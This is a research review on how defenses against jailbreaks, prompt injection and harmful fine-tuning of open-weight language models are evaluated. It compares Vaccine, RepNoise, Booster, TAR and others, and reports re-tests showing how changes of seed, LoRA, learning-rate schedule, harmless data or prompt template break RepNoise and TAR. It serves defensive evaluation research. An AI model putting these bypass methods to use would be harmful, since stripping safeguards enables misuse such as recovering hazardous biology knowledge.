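By 2025, researchers had published many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model answers something it should refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model reads. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers usually tested these defenses on fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic automated attacks that used little compute. They considered this worse than the testing of image classifier defenses a decade earlier.

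"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defenses of four kinds: special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters that screen inputs or outputs, and checks kept secret from the attacker. For each defense, it used whichever type of attack seemed most promising and adapted it to that defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against one defense that relied on training, the success rate rose from 2% with a standard set of attacks to 96% with the adapted ones. The most resistant filter still let through 71% of the adapted attacks.

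More than 500 people also tried to break defenses by hand in a red-teaming competition. On a subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The failure of an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a person would fail too.

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's procedure, so their results cannot be used to rank the 12 defenses against each other. Their attackers changed only the text that a model received. An adversary with open weights can also retrain the model, so there is little reason to expect fine-tuning defenses to be easier to evaluate. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defense robust, only show that determined attempts to break it failed.

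### Attacker choices and analyst choices

An evaluator should summarize results differently over the attacker's choices, such as the random seed, than over the analyst's choices. Suppose an adversary repeats an attack with ten seeds, and nine runs fail but the tenth produces a capable model that answers harmful requests. The adversary will use the tenth model and delete the rest, so the average over the ten runs doesn't describe the model that gets used. For attacker choices, the evaluator should therefore report the maximum, which is the result of the most successful attack.

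An adversary doesn't benefit from the evaluator's choice of judge, and taking the highest harmfulness score across judges would only select the judge that most readily labels outputs harmful. For analyst choices like this one, it is more important that the conclusion stays the same across the options.

Such choices can substantially change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran one well-known automated jailbreak against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying details such as the chat template, the numerical precision and the filter for unusable text. With a system prompt in place, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, though every version was a reasonable implementation of the same attack. Small test sets add uncertainty. Many safety datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts, and if a model answers 75 of 150 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence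 interval runs from about 42% to 58%.

Some choices don't clearly belong to either the attacker or the evaluator. The evaluator usually sets the decoding temperature, but anyone who holds the weights can change it, so an evaluator testing against such an adversary should treat it as part of the attack. Neither of them chooses the seed used to train the defense, because the developer fixes it before release.

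For an ordinary user who fine-tunes a model without ill intent, an average is the right summary. Such users do not search for the setting that does the most damage. They mostly run something conventional once or twice, and a developer wants to know how much harm a defense prevents across all of them. The average should give each setting a weight that reflects how often people use it:

average gain = Σ *w*(*a*) × *G*(*a*, *m*), where the weights *w*(*a*) add up to 1.

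A weighted average can hide a rare but severe failure even when the weights are well chosen, so it helps to report the share of runs that leave the model seriously unsafe.

### The worst-case gain

The right comparison against an adversary is between the worst that can happen with the defense and the worst that can happen without it. For each way of measuring *m*, the worst-case gain is

*W*(*m*) = max over *a* of *H*(undefended; *a*, *m*) − max over *a* of *H*(defended; *a*, *m*).

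Both maxima cover only attacks that satisfy the capability constraint. An evaluator should compute *W* for every reasonable *m* and report the range.

The constraint applies to each model separately, so an attack may count against the undefended model but not the defended one. This credits a defense for making harmful fine-tuning wreck the model. Even if every attack wrecks the defended model, the adversary can still use it as released, so the list of attacks should include doing no fine-tuning. The evaluator also needs to report the defended model's capability before any attack, because otherwise a defense could score well by making the model useless to everyone.

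In an invented example, an evaluator applies three attacks and scores the responses with one judge. All six models remain capable.

| Attack | *H*, undefended | *H*, defended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Maximum | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

A competent adversary would use attack B on the undefended model, reaching 0.82, and attack C on the defended one, reaching 0.76. The worst-case gain is 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06, so the defense hardly limits what such an adversary can do, even though the average gain of 0.46 suggests it is useful.

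If the evaluator added three near-copies of attack A, the average gain would rise from 0.46 to 0.58, but the worst-case gain would stay at 0.06. Qi and colleagues criticize the original report on the defense TAR for averaging over 28 tests, most of which were variations of one attack.

Weak attacks don't affect the worst-case gain because no adversary would choose them. Almost any defense would fail if judged by the smallest gain in the last column (here 0.02), because an attack too weak to harm either model always gives a gain near zero.

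Suppose a second judge scores the same responses to attacks A, B and C, giving the undefended model 0.70, 0.74 and 0.69 and the defended model 0.05, 0.09 and 0.52. The average gain is 0.49, close to the first judge's 0.46, but the worst-case gain is 0.74 − 0.52 = 0.22. The evaluator should report the worst-case gain as a range of 0.06 to 0.22. The judges agree about the attacks that the defense stops but disagree about attack C, which gets through, so someone should read the responses to it.

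Chance inflates the highest of many noisy harmfulness scores, just as it inflates the largest of several measured gains. An evaluator can correct for this by using one set of prompts to choose the most harmful model and another to score it. The evaluator should also search equally thoroughly for attacks on both models being compared, since more attempts on either one tend to raise its highest score.

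The formula may still understate the danger. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack for each image, then averaging over the images. The fine-tuning equivalent is an adversary who keeps several models and uses whichever one answers each request. If two models answer opposite halves of the requests, each scores 0.50 but the pair scores 1.00. But the judge's mistakes also accumulate across models, so this stricter measure requires a more accurate judge.

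### Attackers' costs and burglary ratings

A common objection to worst-case testing is that it hides increases in the effort an attack takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that both write a defamatory article, one immediately and the other only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% failure rate, although the second took ten times the effort. In classical computer security, experts rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. A defense that makes misuse much more laborious might deter most people, even if every determined attacker still succeeds.

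Researchers on image classifiers have given defenses little credit for slowing attacks down. Athalye and colleagues hold that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the amount of computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but only when that amount is beyond current technology, which rules out a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors.

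That standard seems too strict for open-weight models, where no known defense comes close to meeting it and some would-be attackers have little money or skill. Qi and colleagues accept that a defense may be worth having if it makes attacks harder or more expensive for the average attacker, even if it does nothing in the worst case. They propose limiting what is claimed for such a defense, as safe ratings do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

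A developer could make a similar claim about a fine-tuning defense, such as that no attack using LoRA, at most 10,000 examples and at most 50 hours on one processor will raise the harmfulness score above 0.20. The evaluator would then search for the worst case within those limits. Repeating the search at several budgets would also show how much computation an attack needs, much as Ehghaghi and colleagues do by plotting attack success against total computation. If the defended model becomes as harmful as the undefended one only after ten times the computation, the worst-case gain will be large at small budgets and close to zero at large ones.

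A model's protection should be judged by the successful attack that needs the least computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared chat models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times more computation to succeed half the time against the largest model than against the smallest, partly because larger models take more computation to run. For an attack that used stock templates and needed much less computation, the difference was only 2.8 times. Testing only the gradient-based attack would therefore greatly overstate how much protection a larger model provides.

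Raising the cost of an attack also protects open weights less than it protects safes. A burglar must break into each safe separately, but an adversary who has removed a model's safeguards can upload the result for anyone to download at almost no cost. A defense that costs the first attacker $5,000 instead of $50 might therefore delay misuse only until one person spends $5,000. It would do more against someone who needs a private model for an unusual purpose.

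Limited claims can also be too easy to satisfy. A developer could restrict the threat model to the attacks that the defense survives, and the claim would be true but useless. A reasonable limit is one that an attacker needs more resources to exceed, such as money, data or expertise. Changing a seed takes no effort and trying a higher learning rate takes very little, so a claim of security against adversaries should not depend on either staying fixed.

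## How published defenses work and which attacks their papers used

Developers choose what kind of fine-tuning a defense should withstand when they design its training procedure, so a paper's headline results rarely show that choice. Zloczower and colleagues compared the training procedures of fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, and found that they follow four mathematical templates. All fifteen are applied at least partly before the model is released, so they could in principle protect open-weight models.

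### Two strategies and four templates

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can try to prevent either one. Zloczower and colleagues call defenses "anchoring" when they are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. With "self-destruction" defenses, the model may learn the harmful behavior but is meant to lose its general ability in the process.

The templates are formulas for the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A model's loss on a set of answers is high when the model assigns them low probability. Here θ denotes the model's weights, L_h(θ) the loss on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and L_c(θ) the loss on ordinary tasks. A safe model has a high L_h, and an attacker fine-tunes it to lower L_h. Every template builds on L_align(θ), the loss for standard safety training, which is low when the model both refuses harmful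 requests and answers ordinary ones well.

| Template | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to bounded changes | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | |
| Simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| Coupling of harmful learning to capability loss | | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA appears twice because it combines two templates. Some of the other placements are debatable. AntiDote trains a model against artificially generated LoRA patches. Zloczower and colleagues list it under the first template but discuss it with the simulated attacks. LoX enlarges the main changes that safety training has already made to the weights, without any extra training.

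### Robustness to bounded changes: Vaccine

The first template is

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ).

Here δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the developer plans for, and λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Training looks for the change in Δ that does the most damage to safety, then adjusts the weights so the model still refuses after that change.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. Huang et al. found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations for requests that the model had learned to refuse. Both this shift and the model's harmfulness grew with the share of harmful data, so Huang et al. conjectured that the shift causes the loss of safety. Vaccine therefore trains the model to refuse even when its activations shift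 by up to a fixed distance ρ.

Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first finds the gradient *g* of the refusal loss with respect to the activations, which gives the direction of shift that raises the loss fastest. The worst shift of length ρ is then approximately

ε = ρ *g* / ‖*g*‖,

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of *g*. In the second pass, the program adds ε to the activations and updates the weights to lower the loss despite it.

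Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, *g* is (0.3, 0.4) and ρ is 2. The length of *g* is 0.5, so the shift ε is (1.2, 1.6), which raises the loss by about 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.0. To a first approximation, no other shift of the same length would raise the loss more. In a real model the calculation covers every layer, which takes a lot of memory. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) presents T-Vaccine, a version that uses less memory because it shifts only selected layers.

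Vaccine thus prepares a model for fine-tuning that moves its activations by no more than ρ. A higher learning rate, a longer run or more harmful data could each move them further. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tested this indirectly when they used Vaccine as a comparison for their own defense. They attacked Llama-2-7b-chat with harmful examples and scored its answers from 0 to 1:

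| Attack | Undefended | Vaccine, ρ = 1 | Vaccine, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 examples, learning rate 0.00003 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 examples, learning rate 0.00006 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Either using ten times the data or doubling the learning rate removed nearly all of Vaccine's protection, which fits the template. But making the bound ρ ten times larger made almost no difference, so the size of ρ can't be the only thing that limits how much fine-tuning Vaccine withstands.

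### Removal of harmful information: RepNoise

The second template is

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ).

Subtracting β L_h rewards the model for assigning low probability to harmful answers. R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations for harmful text, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. If the model no longer represents harmful content in an organized way, later fine-tuning should have less structure to reuse.

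RepNoise penalizes the distance between the activations for harmful text and random noise, which pushes those activations toward noise in every layer. Rosati and colleagues argue that making harmful answers unlikely isn't enough, because the earlier layers can keep the information needed to produce them. Their results support this. A version without the noise term scored 0.26 after an attack with 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate and 0.70 after one with 10,000, while full RepNoise scored 0.08 and 0.12. Across all six combinations of data size and learning rate, RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13, and the undefended model between 0.47 and 0.74.

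Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise generalizes to kinds of harm left out of the defensive training, but they limit the claim to examples "drawn from the same distribution", so it doesn't cover an attacker whose harmful data differ from the developer's. Nothing in the method prevents further training from rebuilding the structure that the defense removed, and outside testers later found that RepNoise fails under small changes to the attack.

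### Simulated attacks: Booster and TAR

In the third template, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it according to the result:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = the weights after a simulated attack on θ.

*R* penalizes behavior the developer does not want from the model after the attack. In CTRAP, the developer wants the attack to break the model, so training rewards the attacked model for answering ordinary dialogue with a fixed error word. Most of the other defenses in this group reward the attacked model for remaining safe.

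Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate an attack of one step. If *g* is now the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the weights and α is the length of the step, the loss for Booster is

L_align(θ) + λ [L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)], where θ′ = θ − α *g* / ‖*g*‖.

The bracket is the amount by which one attack step lowers the harmful loss. If the loss is 2.0 before the step and 1.6 after it, the bracket equals 0.4, and Booster trains the model toward weights from which the same step would lower the loss by less, perhaps only 0.05. For a short step the bracket is about α‖*g*‖, so Booster in effect makes the harmful gradient small at the released weights. The first steps of a harmful fine-tuning run should then reduce the harmful loss only slightly.

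After enough steps, however, the weights may reach a region where the gradient is no longer small, so longer training and higher learning rates are the obvious gaps in the defense. Antibody reports that the harmfulness of models defended with Booster rose considerably as fine-tuning increased from 10 to 100 epochs, and rapidly as the learning rate increased.

Antibody uses nearly the same penalty as Booster, and according to the paper, its update rule reduces to Booster's if the strength of the penalty stays constant. Its second part operates while a provider fine-tunes the model for a customer. It compares the probability the model assigns to each answer in the customer's data with the probability it assigns to a stock refusal, and gives less weight to examples where the refusal is more likely. In the default test, the penalty alone reduced the harmfulness score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding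 the weighting reduced it to 4.4%, and adding a further refusal term to the safety training reduced it to 1.2%. The 1.2% figure applies only to a fine-tuning service because it depends on the weighting.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, which simulates much longer attacks. At each step of the defensive training, TAR fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps on data the developer wants it to resist. It checks at several points whether the safeguard is holding, then updates the pre-attack weights to make it hold better. Calculating exactly how the pre-attack weights affect the outcome of 64 steps would take too much computation, so TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the pre-attack ones.

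Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of penalty mattered. When they rewarded a high loss on harmful data, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again. To keep a model from giving out hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded it for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, and this eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

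TAR's protection can last longer than the attacks simulated during training. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of those simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. All of the models resisted for a while, and those trained against longer attacks resisted for longer.

The kind of attack also matters. An early version of TAR failed against fine-tuning that used ordinary and hazardous data in sequence. After such attacks, the model scored 58.7% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues then added short attacks of this type to the defensive training, and the score fell to 29.7%. Every simulated attack in their final version used full fine-tuning, a single optimizer and a batch size of 64. For hazardous knowledge, the learning rate was always 0.00002 or 0.00004. The training therefore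 did not cover LoRA or other learning rates.

### Coupling harmful learning to lost capability: SEAM and SDD

The fourth template is

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ).

L_couple favors weights at which learning from harmful data would damage the model's ordinary ability. Unlike the third template, it doesn't simulate an attack.

SEAM, the defense in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), does this through gradients. Let g_h and g_c be the gradients of the harmful loss and the capability loss. A fine-tuning step on harmful data with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_h, which changes the capability loss by about

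−η (g_h · g_c) = −η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and harmful training also improves the model's general ability. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine negative. With gradients of length 1, a cosine of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, each harmful step would raise the capability loss by about 0.005. Over hundreds of steps, the damage could add up to a useless model.

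*SDD* (2025) needs only a special dataset. The developer trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent, high-quality answers about something else, so a request for help with a burglary might get good advice on making compost. An attacker has to undo this training, and the defense is meant to ensure that doing so also damages the model's ability to follow instructions.

Both defenses target an attacker who trains only for harmful answers, leaving open what happens if the attacker also tries to preserve the model's ability. *Self-Destructive Language Model* reports tests of several adaptive attacks but leaves this kind largely to future research. SEAM also uses a single benign dataset, Alpaca, to represent ordinary ability, so the link between harmful training and loss of ability might be weaker for skills that Alpaca hardly covers.

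Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates rely on narrow assumptions about the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. Their experiment with longer attacks mostly supports this. But TAR withstood attacks many times longer than those used in its training, so the templates are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting where a defense will fail.

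### The attacks in the original papers

Four papers that introduce defenses describe their attacks in enough detail to compare them. Each also reports tests of earlier defenses, so together the papers cover thirteen defenses, including three from 2025 or 2026 (Panacea, Antidote and Antibody). BeaverTails, which appears repeatedly, is a public dataset of questions and answers labeled for harm.

| Test | Defenses | Data and harmful share | Learning rate | Length | Benchmark and judge |
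|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues, harmful questions | RepNoise, Vaccine, Security Vectors | BeaverTails, 100% | 0.00003, 0.00006, 0.00008 | 1,000 or 10,000 examples | Harmful questions; classifier trained on BeaverTails |
| Rosati and colleagues, toxic text | RepNoise, Vaccine, Security Vectors | RealToxicityPrompts, 100% | 0.00003, 0.00006, 0.00008 | 351 examples, 4 epochs | Toxic prompts; Perspective API |
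| Tamirisa and colleagues, hazardous biology | TAR, RMU, LLMU | Biology text, 100% in 22 of 26 attacks | 0.000002 to 0.00004 | 500 steps | WMDP multiple-choice questions; no judge |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, refusal | TAR, RepNoise, RR, R2D2 | Toxic-DPO, 100% | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00004 | 541 examples, 10 epochs | HarmBench jailbreak prompts; attack success rate |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea* | Panacea, Vaccine, RepNoise, Booster, Antidote | Ordinary tasks plus BeaverTails, 10% by default | 0.00002 | 1,000 examples, 20 epochs | 1,000 BeaverTails prompts; BeaverTails moderation model |
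| *Antibody* | Antibody, Vaccine, Booster, Lisa | Ordinary tasks plus BeaverTails, 20% by default | 0.00001 | 1,000 examples, 20 epochs | 699 BeaverTails prompts; BeaverTails moderation model |

The last two tests represent a fine-tuning service, where a customer uploads mostly harmless data. Both use the same four ordinary tasks (grade-school math, sentiment, news topics and general instructions) and the same three base models as the tests of Booster. But by default, one uses twice the share of harmful data and half the learning rate of the other. The tests by Rosati and colleagues and by Tamirisa and colleagues, which represent an adversary with open weights, do not share data or judges.

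How strong these attacks look depends heavily on whether one counts training steps or harmful examples. Panacea's default run takes 2,000 steps with a batch size of 10, and the model sees 100 harmful examples 20 times each, or 2,000 in total. Antibody's takes 1,250 steps and includes 4,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. A typical attack on TAR's biology safeguard takes only 500 steps, but with 64 examples per step the model sees 32,000, all on the restricted subject.

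The mixed-data attacks are also fairly weak. In Antibody's default test, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 23.9%, so a defense could lower it by at most 23.9 points. By comparison, the undefended model in TAR's refusal test reached 72.5%. Part of the difference is probably due to Antibody's learning rate, which was low for LoRA, a method that usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

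In the papers on RepNoise, Booster, Panacea and Antibody, BeaverTails supplied the harmful data for both building the defense and running the main attacks. The judge usually came from BeaverTails too. The developers kept the examples separate, so the models weren't tested on what they had memorized. But an attacker would probably use harmful data from another source, and these tests provide little evidence of how well the defenses would work in that case.

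Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology safeguard against 26 attacks, more than any other paper in the table, but the attacks covered a narrow range. Although they varied in optimizer, schedule and batch size, 20 used the same dataset, only two used LoRA, and none had a learning rate above the highest one in TAR's own training. Four used optimizers that normally need much higher learning rates than they were given, so those attacks may barely have changed the model.

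Hossain and colleagues made a similar comparison of the benchmarks in papers on TAR, Vaccine, representation rerouting (RR) and latent adversarial training (LAT). RR changes how a model processes harmful requests, and LAT trains a model to stay safe when someone alters its activations. The comparison covers three safety measures: BeaverTails, which only Vaccine's paper used, and the StrongREJECT benchmark and a GPT-4 judge, which only LAT's paper used. The papers on TAR and RR used none of them. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the papers differ, because it leaves out WMDP and HarmBench, which TAR's paper used. RR's developers were also mainly concerned with jailbreaks. Still, nobody could rank the four methods from their published safety scores.

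This kind of audit can show that a defense was tested against a narrow range of attacks, but not that it fails outside that range. RepNoise might work just as well against harmful data from another source, and the only way to find out is to run a new attack.

### Weaknesses that the papers disclose

Several papers report limits of their defenses. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's robustness varied under LoRA and at some learning rates not used in its training. They suggest that future work could easily fix this by adding those attacks to the training, as they did with the attack that broke their early version. That may work for any one attack, but an adversary can look for another after the developer releases the weights.

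They also disclose that a widely used library had replaced their random seeds with a default, so the test attacks used data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After fixing this error, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The protection was consistent across runs for the first 500 steps and varied after that.

Even without an attack, TAR lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subjects by 10.6 points on average. In the refusal test, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 31.4% of the time before any fine-tuning, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. After the fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's rate was 63.9%, 8.6 points below the undefended model's 72.5%. The RepNoise model's rate was 74.5%, but that model was a version of Llama-2-7B and the TAR model a version of Llama-3-8B, so the comparison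 doesn't isolate the effect of the defense.

Papers usually use few seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged each attack on hazardous knowledge over three seeds. *Antibody* also averages over three, except on the general-instruction task, where it uses one to save money. That task gave by far its worst result, a harmfulness score of 24.2% compared with less than 2% on each of the other three tasks. *Antibody* also includes a useful test of other training lengths and learning rates. The harmfulness score stayed below 10% from 10 to 100 epochs, but began to rise significantly at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the default.

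The Booster paper (Huang et al.) acknowledges that RepNoise and TAR failed in what it calls "corner attack cases", but argues that research on such defenses should continue. Such cases matter much less for a fine-tuning service than for open weights.

### How defenses fare in their rivals' papers

Papers on newer defenses provide some evidence about older ones at settings their developers didn't choose. Huang and colleagues reported that Vaccine reduced harmfulness by up to 9.8% relative to standard safety training. In Antibody's tests, it did worse than standard safety training:

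| Fine-tuning task | Standard safety training, harmfulness (%) | Vaccine, harmfulness (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 36.3 | 44.2 | −7.9 |
| News topics | 34.6 | 39.7 | −5.2 |
| Grade-school math | 23.9 | 23.6 | +0.3 |
| General instructions | 39.5 | 55.9 | −16.5 |

Researchers with a new defense have little reason to find the best settings for an old one, so these figures may understate how well Vaccine works. That concern applies less to the results in *Panacea*, because Vaccine's lead developer co-wrote the paper. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that were 10% harmful and found that those protected by Vaccine or RepNoise became much more harmful as training continued, though more slowly than a model with standard safety training. They concluded that defenses applied before fine-tuning are not enough, and designed Panacea to repair the model afterward.

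### Thousands of steps or several hundred

In 2025, Casper and colleagues reported that developers had claimed their defenses resisted thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defenses withstood several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues restate this comparison with both figures in steps, which implies that the original papers overestimated resistance at least tenfold.

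The original tests suggest that some of the gap comes from a difference in units, since a typical 500-step attack on TAR used 32,000 examples. But the revised TAR paper also reduced its claim from 5,000 steps to hundreds, which is about what the outside testers found.

Step counts can mislead even more for fine-tuning services. Panacea's default run has 2,000 steps, four times as many as TAR's tests, but nine out of ten of its examples are harmless.

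## Re-tests of two defenses under small changes of setup

Only new attacks can show whether a defense fails at settings its developers didn't try. Qi and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran such attacks on RepNoise and TAR. They repeated some of the original attacks on the defended models that the two teams had released, then varied details of the setup.

The re-tests covered RepNoise and TAR because both papers clearly define a threat model and name conditions under which the defense fails. The re-tests were meant to stay within those threat models. Every attack used only fine-tuning, although an adversary with open weights could also edit or delete weights directly. The harmful fine-tuning of RepNoise used only the three learning rates in the original paper. For TAR, the re-tests used the version meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge and ran attacks of 1,000 steps, while its developers had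 originally claimed resistance to 5,000.

The RepNoise results are harmfulness scores from 0 to 1. The TAR results are accuracies on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. These test expert knowledge as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores about 70%, and TAR lowers this to near 25%, the score expected from guessing. An attack succeeds if it raises the accuracy again.

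### Data order and seed

The original RepNoise code presented the attack data in the same order every time and always chose the model's most likely next word, so a repeated run gave an identical result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with this setup. They then turned on shuffling, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times with different seeds.

The published scores lay within the range of the repeats. The original paper reported scores no higher than 0.13 at learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, but the most harmful of the five models at those rates scored almost as high as an undefended model after the same attack.

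Rosati and colleagues supported their comparison with a significance test that gave *p* < 0.001. Their code had no randomness, so the test can't have measured how much the outcome varies between runs. The very small *p*-value therefore didn't rule out that the defense would fail if the data were shuffled.

Re-tests of TAR gave a similar result. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks from the original paper with five random seeds each. The paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those figures also fell within the range of the repeats, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60% accuracy.

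The seed error that TAR's developers later disclosed probably explains part of this, since the original figures came from data orders already used in TAR's training. Zhang (2025) also found, in the MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that the same attack on TAR succeeded under some initializations and failed under others.

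Five runs can show that an attack sometimes works, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often. If one of the five runs breaks a defense, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1% to 72%. An adversary who can repeat the attack a few more times doesn't need a better estimate.

### Training software

The RepNoise and TAR teams each wrote their own program for running the attacks. Qi and colleagues replaced both with a widely used one from the open-source AI software company Hugging Face. Attacks on RepNoise became more successful and more consistent, and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became generally more stable and successful.

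The paper attributes the difference for RepNoise to the training program alone, but its appendix lists other changes. The original program trained the model to predict the answers, the harmful requests and the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. The replacement trained it only on the answers. The new tests also sampled the model's responses with some randomness, whereas the old ones always took the most likely word. It isn't clear how much each change contributed, but training on filler was a mistake that probably made the original attack weaker than its developers intended.

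The same appendix reports that about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train RepNoise and to attack it. This overlap could have biased the result in either direction, because both the defense and the attack had used test questions for training. Qi and colleagues therefore built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a new test set of 699 questions, with no overlap among the training, attack and test data. They found no significant difference between the attacked models with and without RepNoise.

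### Learning-rate schedule and LoRA

One of the original attacks on TAR used a 30-step warmup and then a constant learning rate. Its results varied widely between seeds, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup to 100 steps and let the rate decay afterward. The attack then consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. They estimated that both versions needed the same amount of computation.

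The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA also mattered. In the original TAR tests, two attacks differed only in this choice, and the LoRA attack largely broke the defense. TAR's developers had reported this, and the re-test confirmed it. LoRA is among the least compute-intensive and most common ways to fine-tune a model, so an adversary would be likely to try it early.

### Harmless training data

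RepNoise is supposed to remove harmful information from the model, and TAR is supposed to remove hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues proposed testing this by training the model on data that doesn't contain that information. If the model has really lost it, the training should not bring it back.

The RepNoise model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples of two kinds. One set taught the model to adopt an obedient persona while answering innocent questions, and the other came from the Alpaca instructions. Fine-tuning on either set brought back much of the harmful behavior on three benchmarks. The runs took less than half the computation of the largest original attack on RepNoise.

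This conflicts with the original paper, in which Rosati and colleagues report that they tried both kinds of harmless fine-tuning and found that RepNoise can mitigate the damage. The two teams' training probably differed in some detail. Whatever the reason, a result that reverses between two reasonable versions of the same test only weakly supports a general claim.

Rosati and colleagues also have direct evidence that RepNoise removes some information. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless inputs using only the model's activations. The classifiers were less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original, and attacking the RepNoise model with harmful data did not restore their accuracy. RepNoise may therefore remove some of the information, but not enough to prevent the behavior from returning.

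Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR-defended model only on the "retain set", text on which TAR's training was meant to preserve performance, and the model's accuracy on hazardous biology largely recovered. That run used nearly three times the computation of the other attacks. The retain set also seems to come from a biology-related collection with the cellular biology texts removed, so it may not be completely unrelated to the test.

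Tamirisa and colleagues report a milder test that TAR passed. They fine-tuned the model on economics texts at a tenth of the learning rate used in the re-test. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. An ordinary user who fine-tunes at a low learning rate on a subject far from hazardous biology may therefore leave the safeguard in place.

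### Prompt template and answer extraction

Some of the hazardous knowledge in TAR models could be retrieved without fine-tuning. TAR's developers released two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) of the biology version, v1 and v2. The attacks described above used v2, at the developers' request. Qi and colleagues also examined v1, which scored about 25% on the standard test. That test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability of coming next.

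When they put the same questions in Llama 3's chat template, v1 mostly replied in sentences. The probability of the first letter was then a poor guide to its answer, so they had GPT-4o and, separately, people read the full replies and identify the chosen option. They counted replies with no identifiable choice as wrong, so vague answers could not raise the score. By either method, v1 scored above 45%.

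They also varied the prompt while still comparing only the four letters. The preprint gives accuracies with and without the chat template, and with and without the special marker that signals the start of a text:

| Prompt | Undefended (%) | TAR v1 (%) | TAR v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
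| Chat template and start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

Adding the start marker alone raised v1's accuracy by almost 16 points and the undefended model's by about 2. With both additions, the gap between the undefended model and v1 shrank from 47 points to 15. Part of this narrowing is an artifact, because the chat template lowers the undefended model's score when only letters are scored. A comparison that tests both models in the same way can still be unfair if the test suits neither of them.

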